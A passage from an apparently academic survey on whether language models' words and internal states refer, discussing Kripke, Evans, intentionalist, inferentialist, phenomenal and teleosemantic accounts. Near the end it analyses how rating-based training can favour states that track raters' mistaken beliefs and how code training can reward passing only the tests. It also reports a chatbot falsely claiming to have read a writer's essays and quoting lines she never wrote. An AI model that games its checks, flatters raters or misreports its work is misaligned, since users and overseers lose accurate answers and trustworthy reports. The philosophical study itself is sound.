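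He also denies that models use words in just the same way as people do, because models learn words as vectors that reflect statistics and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. He takes Koch's phrase more literally than Koch's argument requires. Two people can learn a name in different ways and use it differently, yet still refer to the same person, and Koch only needs the reference to stay the same. It is less clear that training guarantees sameness of reference. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of words in the text, and that distribution alone fits many assignments of reference. Koch has to say that the match preserves reference because of where the distribution came from, so that a model can join a practice by copying it closely enough.

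*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's words inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer is using the books as data, and the meaning of the sentences is irrelevant to the count. According to the essay, training likewise uses people's posts as evidence about sequences of words. The essay partly relies here on ChatGPT's account of its own workings, which is weak evidence. The comparison is also imperfect, because nobody could learn how to use "and" from the count, whereas training produces a system that uses the name "Kant" much as Kant's readers do. What those readers meant is also a large part of why their words occur in that order.

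The essay instead traces the reference to the designers' intentions, as with the reading on a thermostat. In another example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel". The name refers to the father, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind, because he once entered it on a form and the people who set up the system intended such names to pick out customers.

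A model's designers never specified whom "Peano" refers to, and many of them have probably never heard of him. Their intention would have to be general, for instance that the model's names should refer to whoever people use those names for. That may be enough, since the thermostat's designer had no particular day's temperature in mind either. But then the designers' intention connects the model's use of "Peano" to Peano only through the community's history with his name. On this reading, the proposal supplies the link that Koch needed and attributes the intention to the designers instead of the model.

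Green's own argument relies on sensitivity to grammar rather than on causal chains. He borrows J. L. Austin's term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a language, with sensitivity to its grammar. An English speaker who knows no Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka" in this way if she knows that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. Her words then mean that a dog barks, though she doesn't know what they mean. If dust settled into the same letters, it wouldn't form words. Green argues that models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so their words carry their usual meaning, including words like "if" and "every" as well as names.

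The argument is attractively modest, but sensitivity to grammar can't fully explain what a model's words refer to. Suppose that a model trained on Twin Earth prints "Water is wet". English and Twin English have the same grammar, so grammar can't explain why this model's "water" refers to XYZ rather than H₂O. The explanation has to specify which language the words belong to, and that depends on the history of the model's training text.

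### Borrowing without a chain of intentions

Gareth Evans doubted that the intention Kripke described, to use a name as earlier speakers did, was enough to fix reference even for people. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood the reports he heard and applied it to the island, though he meant to use it as others did. If that intention were enough, the name would still refer to the mainland. Evans proposed that a name refers to the "dominant causal source" of the information that speakers associate with it. Most of the information people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, so the name refers to the island.

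Evans thought of this information as something like belief, which seems to exclude a system without mental states. Koch avoids this problem with "anthropocentric abstraction", a method from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). We take a theory of human reference, remove whatever is merely peculiar to humans, and see whether the rest applies to machines. Koch replaces the beliefs with a model's stored data about which words occur around "Madagascar". On this view, the model's word refers to the island because the island is the dominant source of what people wrote about it.

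Such a method risks removing something essential. A search engine's index also stores which words occur near "Madagascar", and most of that data goes back to the island. We could say that the index refers to the island, but presumably only in the way a printed gazetteer does.

Evans's later work suggests a more modest role for models. He distinguished people who produce a naming practice from people who consume it. The producers of the practice of calling Aristotle "Aristotle" knew the man, could recognise him and added to what others said about him. Everyone alive today is a consumer, who uses the name based on some of this information. A text-only model would be a consumer of every name it uses, which makes it unlike any human. But Evans required even consumers to intend to take part in the practice, so anyone who applies his distinction to models has to drop that requirement or show that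 models meet it.

In Ruth Millikan's theory of language, a word is a kind of tool that people keep reproducing because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. What a particular use of a word means depends on this line of descent, whatever the speaker had in mind. If ants leave a trail that spells "Peano", the name's usefulness plays no part in explaining the trail, which is an accident. It does help to explain why a model prints the name, because people wrote the name where it was useful and so shaped the statistics that the model learned. But the same is true of a crude program that always prints the word that most often follows the last one. If descent is all that a word needs to have meaning, then that program's words have meaning too. Some will see this as an objection to applying the theory so generously, while others will conclude that a word needs very little to have meaning.

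### A new name for a new thing

All these accounts explain how a model might use existing words, but a new name like "Marion Starlight" has no earlier use to inherit reference from. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem, and they raise it against the view that language models, like libraries and photocopiers, are technologies for passing on what people have said. They still defend that view for new sentences made of existing words, because such sentences can get their meaning from the human text they depend on.

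Suppose an engineer leaves a model working through a company's server logs overnight. The model finds a fault in which memory fills up whenever two particular jobs overlap. It writes in its notes, "I'll call this fault Vessock", and an hour later, "Vessock occurred again at 03:10." In the morning the engineer checks the logs, finds that the two jobs did not overlap at 03:10, and concludes that the second note is false. It seems to have been a false note about that fault even before she read it. At that point, no person had ever used the word "Vessock" or thought about the fault.

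Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by a description as well as by pointing, and Koch thinks that models could in principle do so too. "Fault", "memory" and "overlap" in the naming sentence are old words, and "I'll call this" is a familiar English formula for introducing a name. If the old words have derived reference, the new name can get its reference from them. The later note then repeats the name from the earlier one, in a very short chain. Similarly, a customer-service program can assign the number 4471 to a complaint that nobody has read. The number refers to that complaint, and all the intentions involved belong to the people who set up the numbering. So coining a new name doesn't by itself show that a model has intentions.

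The case is harder if the model never writes the naming sentence and just starts using "Vessock" in its notes, consistently and only when the two jobs overlap. Then no English formula connects the name to the fault, and nobody has set up a rule for it. The engineer can work out what the name stands for by asking which fault would make sense of the notes, but that leaves open what made it stand for that fault during the night.

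Lederman and Mahowald would again appeal to the model's intention. Alternatively, some state inside the model may track the overlapping jobs and control when the name appears. That state might explain the name's reference without being an intention, though we would still need to explain what makes it about the fault. Or perhaps the engineer gave the name its reference in the morning, in which case the 03:10 note was neither true nor false when the model wrote it. This answer is consistent, but it becomes awkward if a second program reads the notes and reschedules the jobs before the engineer wakes up, because the name would then have helped prevent a fault it supposedly didn't yet refer to.

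That isn't decisive, because a signal inside a thermostat can also work without anyone reading it, and few people would say the signal names anything. But the example does show that inheritance can't be the whole explanation. If "Vessock" referred to the fault during the night, and neither an English formula nor a designer's rule made it do so, then something in how the model itself processed the logs did.

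### A photocopier, a child and a model

Even if a model does inherit reference for old names such as "Peano", that reference could be genuine or derived. If Luke photocopies his notes, the "Peano" on the copy has only derived reference, which comes from Luke. The photocopier would reproduce a photograph of the ants' trail just as faithfully, and that copy would be as meaningless as the trail.

A child hears the name "Napoleon" on a bus and asks, "Who's Napoleon?" Her question is about Napoleon, and she depends on other people for this as much as the photocopier depends on Luke. But her curiosity is about him whether or not anyone interprets it, so it has genuine intentionality. Reference can therefore be both inherited and genuine. Otherwise, hardly anyone alive today would have a genuine thought about Napoleon, since we all got his name from others. The chain of speakers who passed the name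 to her settles whom she is curious about, but it doesn't make her curious, since a photocopier at the end of the same chain wouldn't be curious about anything.

Unlike a photocopier, a model can write new sentences. It can also introduce its own confusion of Peano with Gödel, whereas a photocopier can only pass on Luke's. A model is like the child only if it has internal states that would be about something without any interpreter. If it does, a chain running through its training text might well determine that one of them is about Peano. But the arguments from history don't show that it has such states. Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues only that their words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen also ask about the words and set aside whether the model itself refers. Luke would still have his false belief about Peano if everyone stopped reading his messages, but the history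 of the name gives us no reason to think that a model would have any comparable state if everyone stopped reading its output.

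## Does reference need a speaker who intends, answers for or experiences what is said?

The "Peano" on a photocopy of Luke's notes gets its reference from Luke, but a new sentence from a language model has no such author. Some philosophers conclude that the model's words refer to nothing, because they think reference needs a speaker who intends to say something. Others require a speaker who can answer for what she says, or one who has conscious experience. But these may be requirements for something other than reference, such as asserting or understanding a claim. In that case, a model's words could refer even if the model met none of them.

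### Which bat is in the window?

Bender and Koller built communicative intent into their definition of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for a similar requirement, and reach a more sweeping conclusion:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models don't have them.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

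To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Sita thinks she sees the animal, but everyone around her can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention settles which word she used, even though another interpretation fits the situation better. They also consider a version in which Sita can't tell which kind of bat it is. It would then be odd for her to say the sentence, presumably because she has no particular meaning in mind.

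Other expressions raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers assume that Maya was wearing the glasses, but anyone who knows that Sita has poor eyesight may take the second sentence to explain how she saw Maya. If Malik is a five-year-old who measures 130 cm, "Malik is quite tall" is true when we compare him with other five-year-olds and false when we compare him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct. They conclude that the sentence about the glasses would be meaningless if a model without intentions produced it, because nothing would determine what the model had said.

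That conclusion is hasty. Even if nothing determines who wore the glasses, it may still be clear that somebody did, and the word "glasses" still has its meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument, though, which also covers words with a single meaning. A string of letters means nothing by itself. It gets its meaning from the conventions of a language, and those could have been different. In Canadian English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, while in British English it may be about the luggage space of a car. Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. Any string could belong to countless possible languages, so on this argument every word needs a speaker who is using it as a word of one language in particular. (She can't mean whatever she likes by it. In Toronto, Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car, because she has no reason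 to expect her listeners to understand.)

But with "boot", the intention selects the language, whereas with "bat" it selects between two meanings that English already provides. A speaker may have to choose between meanings each time, but a lasting connection to a community of speakers might select the language just as well as an intention does. Koch thinks that training provides such a connection.

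Hattiangadi and Schoubye's thought experiment seems to count against this. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with English grammar but very different meanings, and the statistics of the text were the same. The model would have the same weights and print the same sentences. They take this to show that models respond to statistical patterns and not to whether their output is intelligible. They may be right, but an externalist can accept this and treat the two models as another Twin Earth pair, identical inside but with words that differ in meaning.

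### Do models lack the intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest attitudes of a speaker, since small children use words meaningfully without any concept of a convention. On their account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. She means the animal if the first concept explains why she said "bat", and her implicit intention consists only of this explanatory connection.

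They give several reasons for denying models even this much. Software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, so the tokens need not match units of meaning. The token "bat" has the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can process images or protein data, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for language. Models are trained to predict tokens, so any implicit intentions they might have would be intentions to predict tokens. Finally, when Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers a subway route and finds words for it, whereas a model only samples one token after another, partly at random.

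The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector the computation starts with. After a few layers of attention, "bat" has a different vector in a text about caves than in a text about cricket. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Emily Reif and colleagues tested whether such vectors separate the senses of a word in BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in missing words. For each dictionary sense of a word, they averaged the vectors from sentences that used it in that sense, and assigned new occurrences to the nearest average. This method chose the right sense at least as well as the best systems of the time. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap. A chatbot about to write "bat" has only the earlier words, but these are often enough to settle the sense.

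Random sampling isn't a strong reason either. A person who tosses a coin to decide between two answers still says something definite. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model's possible answers can contradict one another, unlike the different ways Sita might describe her route. That counts against attributing a stable belief to the model, but it doesn't show that each answer is meaningless.

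They could reply that separate vectors for the two kinds of "bat" may only mark two patterns of word use, since any set of vectors has many possible interpretations. That is fair, but by their own account, a model that wrote "bat" because of a state representing the animal would have the implicit intention. Evidence like Reif's suggests that models have distinct states for the two senses, so the remaining question is whether one of those states is about the animal. Their second premise therefore depends on whether a model's internal states have content, so it can't be independent evidence that those states lack content.

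An interpretationist would attribute the intentions to the model more directly, wherever they explain its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* stresses that the model wouldn't need to be conscious for this.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the appeal to deference the same way they argue for their second premise. They agree that a student can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him, but they say she has to defer to the people she got the name from. She does this by acquiring a concept of Peano that explains her later uses of the name. If she then gave the name to a pet, she would need a second concept for the pet. They think a model has no such concepts, so it can't defer to anyone.

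They also object that if Evans's dominant source fixes what a name refers to, then when a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, its "Muhammad" might refer to the boxer Muhammad Ali. This is a good objection to any theory that gives each string of letters a single source. It is weaker if reference also depends on how the model processes the name in context, because this conversation presumably contains the customer's details and nothing about boxing.

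### Can context and convention do the work?

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise instead. They doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but hold that meaning is "a low bar" which chatbots' outputs can clear even if chatbots have no mental states. They argue that human language already rests on social conventions and mechanical processing. People usually communicate what they intend, but what they say can still differ from what they had in mind.

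In one of their examples, a doctor wants Mary, the patient in Room 9, to have her medication at six. His watch says four, so he points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. In another example, the doctor accidentally sends the nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a test.

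Both cases show that words can mean something the speaker didn't intend. But the doctor meant to say something each time, so the cases don't show that words can have a meaning when nobody intends anything. Leighton's example in *Do LLMs Speak?* comes closer to showing that. Someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" without wanting to tell anyone anything, and a passer-by can still read the note and plan accordingly. However, the scribbler knows English, so the note's meaning may still depend on the lighter attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind.

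It is also puzzling that Sita's intention overrides the context while the doctor's does not. Perhaps intention selects between words that share a spelling, while context determines whom a pronoun refers to. In *Context and Coherence* (2021), Stojnić argued that linguistic conventions about how sentences connect can settle what pronouns refer to. If the sentence about the red glasses explains how Sita saw Maya, "she" refers to Sita, and if it describes what Sita saw, "she" refers to Maya. An intentionalist will ask what decides between these connections when the text leaves both open. One can answer that sometimes nothing does, and that such a sentence is indeterminate when a model prints it. In many other sentences, the context does determine the referent.

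Convention also has an advantage over the designers' intentions, to which *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals, because it doesn't require a designer to decide what each phrase will refer to. The "you" in a bank's form letter refers to the customer because people set up the letter that way. But as Stone and Stojnić point out, no designer decided that ChatGPT should write "those pieces" to refer to a particular user's essays.

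### Meaning by pretence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that people can learn from a chatbot's meaningless output because they give it "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They hold that nothing makes "bat" stand for the animal in this output, and that the reader chooses that interpretation because it makes the answer relevant and is more likely to teach her something. Mallory defends a similar view, on which the outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a game of make-believe.

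If ants left a trail that spelled "A bat is stuck in the window", anyone who believed it would be right only by luck. Chatbots, by contrast, are often right about bats. Pretence can't explain the difference, since the reader pretends in both cases. Part of the explanation must be that training made the chatbot's sentences tend to be true when people read them as English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this, because people can also learn from tree rings, which are reliable but have no linguistic meaning. Still, chatbot output is much less like the ants' trail than their comparison suggests.

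Stone and Stojnić object that criticising chatbots also requires treating their words as meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. We can call these claims false only if we give its words their ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the claims were false within the pretence. Such paraphrases are cumbersome, as Stone and Stojnić say, but a cumbersome paraphrase can still be correct.

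A better objection is that ersatz meaning is hard to tell apart from derived meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a string can be read in many possible languages, so the fact that we can read it as English doesn't give it a meaning. But English is a language people actually speak. The model learned from English text, and its users follow the conventions of English when they read its output. If those conventions give a printed page its meaning, it isn't clear why they should give a chatbot's sentence only an ersatz one. The argument from intention weakens the case for derived reference less than its conclusion suggests, and it doesn't settle whether the model's own states are about anything.

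### Answering for what one says

Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, places models between a printed page and a person. Their intentionality is derived, like that of a symbol on a map, but "dynamic" because they produce new sentences that suit the context. It isn't original because models lack the standing of a subject whom others can hold to its commitments. Tortoreto calls this the "answerability gap", and describes models as semantic parasites that use meanings they don't own.

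Tortoreto isolates the gap by comparing a model's states with people's implicit beliefs. Both are spread across a network, learned statistically and hard to inspect. But if a manager's unspoken assumption about a job applicant turns out to be wrong, we can ask him to account for it. Tortoreto thinks training on human ratings doesn't close the gap, because it only adjusts a model to someone else's standards. A system with a different architecture could in principle close it.

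Tortoreto says that models don't occupy "the space of reasons", a phrase that comes from Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that to credit someone with knowledge is to place them in a space where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom turned this idea into a theory of meaning, called inferentialism, in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" at red things. A person who says "That's red" may respond to the same things, but she also commits herself to the claim that the thing is coloured and not green, and others may ask what entitles her to say so. Speakers keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, and for Brandom, a claim has its content because of its role in this practice.

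This account explains reference through the way people report each other's commitments. Suppose Tom's neighbour says, "The seat of Lamar County has a metro." Tom's sister might report that the neighbour believes *of* Paris, Texas, that it has a metro. She uses her own name for the town, whether or not the neighbour knows it, because she takes the two expressions to pick out one place. "Of" introduces what she would investigate to check whether he is right. So on this account, aboutness depends on a practice in which people can compare commitments made in different words.

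The practice also extends outside language. Sellars distinguished moves between sentences from "entry" moves, such as seeing a coconut and reporting it, and "exit" moves, such as saying one will fetch it and then doing so. Inferentialism therefore demands more than the short-armed conceptual role that Piantadosi and Hill rely on. A text-only model makes no entry or exit moves of its own, though the people it talks to make both.

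Speakers may need to be answerable only when they assert something, not whenever they refer. An actor who says on stage that Paris is burning isn't answerable for whether it is, and someone who says "Suppose that Paris is in Texas" doesn't commit herself to its being there. Neither makes an assertion, but both refer to Paris. Brandom could reply that they can refer to it only because other people use the name to make assertions. That is plausible, but the requirement would then apply to the whole practice rather than to each speaker, and a model's words might meet it too.

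Leighton develops a view of this kind. When a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, the model apologises and corrects itself, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Leighton calls such a model sensitive to norms without being responsible to them. Its sentences are "commitment-apt", since people can challenge them, draw inferences from them and withdraw them, while the responsibility belongs to whoever built, deployed or used the model. What a sentence is about, Leighton argues, can't be separated from what would count as getting it wrong and having to take it back. A sentence can meet this condition even if the system that printed it can't take responsibility for anything. (Nor does repeating the mistake count against reference. A person with severe amnesia might make it again every morning, and would be talking about Australia each time.)

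Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, separates belief from assertion in a different way. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. Frankish thinks we can best predict such answers by attributing to ChatGPT a belief about where the wedding took place. But he attributes only one basic desire to it, to play a "chat game" of giving suitable replies. On this view, it says things without asserting, advising or warning.

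He also admits that one could instead attribute to the model a belief about the *sentence* "Balzac was married in Berdychiv", and suspects that this would predict the same answers. If so, a model's lack of answerability doesn't prevent it from having beliefs, but we can't tell from its conversation whether they are about Balzac. Frankish's case for a single desire depends on chatbots only producing text, so it doesn't obviously extend to models that run code or operate a computer.

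Commitment may also depend on intentionality, which would be a problem for Tortoreto's proposal. Keshet argues that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, because a person who means to keep a promise must already have an intention that is about a future action and that she recognises as her own. If so, owning commitments can't be what makes her intentionality original. An inferentialist can answer that other people confer the status of being committed, much as a referee can rule a player offside without the player thinking about it. But the referee has to think about the player to make the ruling, so we can still ask what makes the referee's thought about her.

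Animals also pose a problem for the view that original intentionality requires answerability. A dog that digs for a bone in the wrong place can't justify anything, but it is natural to say that the dog has misremembered where the bone is. Anyone who holds the view has to explain this error away. Answerability is more plausible as a condition of assertion.

### Experience as the source of aboutness

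Some philosophers think that original intentionality comes from consciousness. In a 2002 paper, Terence Horgan and John Tienson used the term "phenomenal intentionality" for the aboutness that a state has just because of what it is like to be in it. Imagine a brain in a vat whose experiences exactly match those of a woman looking at a coconut. It seems to the brain, too, that something round and brown is in front of it. The brain is mistaken, so its experience must present things as being a certain way, even though it has never had any contact with coconuts.

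Horgan and Tienson extend this to thought and language. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about relatives who visit or about going to see them. They hold that hearing it with one meaning is a different experience from hearing it with the other, even if the sounds are the same. Supporters also claim that experience can settle questions that theories based on behaviour or structure leave open. W. V. Quine had argued that everything a speaker says and does about rabbits also fits an interpretation on which her word refers to connected parts of rabbits. Horgan and others reply that someone thinking about a rabbit has no doubt whether she is thinking of a rabbit or of its connected parts.

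Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici agree that consciousness is the source of original intentionality, but they treat unconscious states differently. Kriegel holds that an unconscious state can have content derivatively, if an ideal conscious interpreter would attribute that content to it. A model's states might then have derived content in much the same way as a person's unconscious beliefs do. Mendelovici identifies genuine intentionality with consciousness, and allows unconscious states at most a derived kind of representation that isn't genuine intentionality. On either view, a model without experience has no original intentionality, however well its states track the world. Its sentences could still have derived reference, as the sentences on a printed page do.

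Even if experience supplies some content, it can't fix reference by itself, since people on Earth and Twin Earth have matching experiences of what they call "water" but refer to different substances. Someone who thinks reference requires experience can reply that experience sets a condition, such as being the clear liquid in the local rivers, and the environment determines what meets it. Names are harder to explain this way, because the chain of speakers that connects a name to Feynman rather than to Gell-Mann may make no difference to the speaker's experience.

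Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious model might mean nothing by its words. He imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. She is conscious and copies them on purpose, but they mean nothing to her. Horgan and Tienson could agree without giving up phenomenal intentionality, since she experiences the shapes and ink but doesn't have the experience of understanding the signs. But the example does show that discovering consciousness in a model wouldn't tell us whether its experiences had anything to do with what its sentences mean. And if one of the hieroglyphs is a pharaoh's name, the copy still refers to him, so a sign can refer to something even when the person who produces it doesn't understand it.

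Unconscious perception more directly challenges the claim that genuine content requires experience. Damage to the brain's main visual area can leave people with blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when researchers ask them to guess where a light is, some point to it far more often than chance would predict. The natural explanation is that a state in their visual system represents the light's position, and misrepresents it when they point to the wrong place. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality can say that the state only carries information, or that its content is derived. But the information explains the successful guesses, and the patient gets the others wrong whether or not anyone interprets her brain. If the state itself is in error then, something other than experience must set the standard it fails to meet. Many philosophers look for that standard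 in the visual system's function.

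## Can training give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world?

When a patient with blindsight points to the wrong place, their visual system has failed to perform its function, in roughly the sense that a heart fails when it stops pumping blood. The heart's failure doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Teleosemantics, a family of theories, extends this idea to content by holding that a state's content depends on what selection or training shaped it to track. If training can give a language model's states functions, as evolution did for states of the visual system, some of the model's states could be about the world whether or not anyone interprets them.

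### The frog, the fly and the pellet

Certain cells in a frog's eye fire when something small and dark moves across its view, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Usually the thing is a fly. But if someone flicks an airgun pellet past the frog, the cells fire and the frog snaps at that too. For a theory based on correlation, this is the disjunction problem again, with flies-or-pellets in place of fire-or-fog. Teleosemantics looks instead at why frogs have such cells:

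1. In the frog's ancestors, the firing carried information about flies, because it made the presence of a fly more probable.
2. Other parts of the frog used this information to aim the tongue.
3. Frogs with these cells therefore ate better and left more offspring, which is why frogs today have them.

On this view, a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait still exists. A trait keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, so the cells can have the function of signalling flies even when they fire at a pellet. This provides the standard of correctness that correlation couldn't. The view also explains why information isn't enough for content. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as Cojocariu notes, but nobody thinks they have content. Presumably no tree ever did better because its rings matched its age, so the rings don't have the function of indicating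 it.

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's cells signal. Ruth Millikan focuses on the systems that use the signal. The tongue and stomach do their job only if there is food where the tongue lands, so she takes the firing to mean something like "food there", which is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. Karen Neander focuses on what the eye can respond to. Natural selection favoured eyes that respond to small, dark, moving things because such things in a pond are mostly edible. She therefore takes the firing to mean something like "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellet even though it isn't food. On her view, an error would require something like a damaged cell that fires when nothing is moving.

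Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), gives a large role to feedback during an individual's life, which can create functions as evolution does. He assigns a state whatever content most directly explains how the system performs its tasks. He also allows a structural match to give a state content if the system uses the match.

Shea's inclusion of learning matters for language models because their internal states come from training, not evolution. The disagreement over the pellet matters too, because the same history can support a content further out in the world (food) or one nearer to the system (small, dark, moving things). A similar choice arises when a chatbot is trained on people's ratings of its answers.

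### Two conditions for a language model

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply these theories to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they first circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in February 2026. They argue that for a state to be about a thing, it must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

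Models trained on text meet the information condition fairly easily, because text carries information about the things people write about. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think it matters that this information comes through other people, because much human knowledge does too. Ordinary people can think about enriched uranium, for example, though hardly any of them have been near it. But the octopus's coconut state carries information about several things, so the selection condition is needed to determine which of them it is about.

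Training is a kind of selection because it weakens the connections that produce low-scoring outputs and keeps the patterns of activity that improve the score. Models don't breed, so this is more like a person's learning than like biological evolution. Cojocariu, who rejects the argument, accepts that training is genuine selection but disputes what it selects for.

The most obvious function training could give a model's internal states is predicting the next token, and those predictions are judged against the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can serve one function by serving another, as a heart supplies the body with oxygen by pumping blood. A model might likewise produce the right tokens by tracking facts about the world. They make this argument most confidently about post-training.

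### Sydney or Canberra

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and the model has two internal states that could determine its answer. One tracks the city that people most often name, say Sydney, and the other tracks the actual capital, Canberra.

Pretraining doesn't favour the truth here. Suppose that, of the passages in the training text that name a capital for Australia, 60% name Sydney and 40% name Canberra. If nothing else in the passages helps to tell them apart, and the model gives Sydney the probability p and Canberra 1 − p, its average prediction error is

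L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = 0.6. A model that always predicted Canberra would do much worse. The state that tracks the fact is still useful, because atlases and encyclopedias name Canberra and a model can often recognise that sort of text. So pretraining can favour keeping both states.

In post-training, the developers ask raters to compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. A common method fits a score r to these choices, so that

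P(raters prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

and then trains the model to write high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. (Another method does without the separate score and directly makes the preferred answers more probable.) If the raters choose "Canberra", that answer gets the higher score. Training then gives more influence to the state that tracks the capital and less to the state that tracks what people say.

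According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the state that training selects meets both conditions. It carries information about the capital, and training kept it because that information led to true answers. If the same part of the model later leads it to print that the capital of New Zealand is Auckland, that part has failed at its function, and the model has made a mistake about New Zealand. A model can make many such mistakes and still have states with this function, just as a frog can see flies even if it often misses them.

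Jumbly Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that this gives post-training too large a role. Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, so it would be odd if a relatively minor adjustment made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they never meant to explain the abilities. A simple animal can have states that are about things, while a very capable system might have none, so how much a stage of training improves performance doesn't show how much it contributes to content. They seem right, but if the whole difference depends on the ratings, we need to look closely at what earns a high rating.

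### What the ratings select for

The score r depends on what the raters choose, and not on where Australia's parliament sits. Imagine a hundred questions, each with a popular answer. In 80 cases the popular answer is true and the raters accept it. In 15 it is false and the raters know better, as they do with Canberra. In the last 5 it is false and the raters believe it. An internal state could then lead to a rewarded answer this many times:

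| What the state tracks | Popular answer is true (80) | False, and raters know it (15) | False, but raters believe it (5) | Total rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people say | 80 | 0 | 5 | 85 |
| The fact | 80 | 15 | 0 | 95 |
| What the raters believe | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

Training would favour the fact over the popular answer, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires, but it would favour the raters' beliefs over both.

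How much this matters depends on whether the model can predict which five answers the raters have wrong. If their mistakes are haphazard, the model can't predict them from the questions, so it can't do better than to track the facts. But a model can learn to predict widespread misconceptions. It can also learn that raters like answers that sound confident or agree with them.

A frog that swallows a pellet gets no meal, whatever anyone believes about pellets, so natural selection doesn't favor swallowing them. But when a model is trained on human ratings, a rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the answer "Sydney".

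A defender of the argument can reply that the raters chose "Canberra" because they had learned that it is the capital, and they learned this because it is true. So the city helps explain why training kept the model's internal state, even though the raters' belief is a more immediate cause. Neander faces the same question about the light that reaches the frog's eye. She thinks the eye responds to the light as a means of responding to the moving thing, not the other way round.

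For training on ratings, however, this test suggests that tracking the facts is only a means of pleasing the raters. When the raters' beliefs differ from the facts, training strengthens whatever internal states follow the beliefs.

Something that serves as a means to an end can still have a function. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though pumping blood is a means of supplying the body with oxygen. So an internal state that survived training because it got capital cities right may well be about capital cities. The argument fails where the raters share a mistake, because training did not reward any state for tracking the fact in those cases.

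Even in those cases, the model's state would still be about something. If its function is to track what raters believe about Australia, it is about their beliefs, which are as much a part of the world as Canberra is. The model would have genuine intentionality towards those beliefs but only quasi-intentionality towards Canberra.

### Answers that a program can check

Since 2025, developers have widely used automatic checks instead of raters, especially for mathematics and programming. A program compares the model's final number with a stored answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests.

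Replacing a human rater with a program changes very little for a question like the capital of Australia. Somebody had to enter "Canberra" in the answer key, and if they had entered "Sydney", the program would reward "Sydney" every time. The key records one person's belief, and it may even be less reliable than a careful rater, who might look the answer up.

Running code is different because success depends partly on what the computer does, and not on anyone's opinion of it. If a model writes a program to sort a list and the list comes out unsorted, the program has failed, even if everyone who read it expected it to work. The computer's behaviour plays the same part as the frog's empty stomach. People's beliefs still matter, because people choose the tests. Training may reward code that handles only the tested lists, and it then selects for a state that tracks the tests.

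So automatic checks strengthen the argument, but mainly for states about numbers and programs. They help much less with states about coconuts and cities, because a checking program has no information about these until a person or an instrument supplies it.

### When predicting text might be enough

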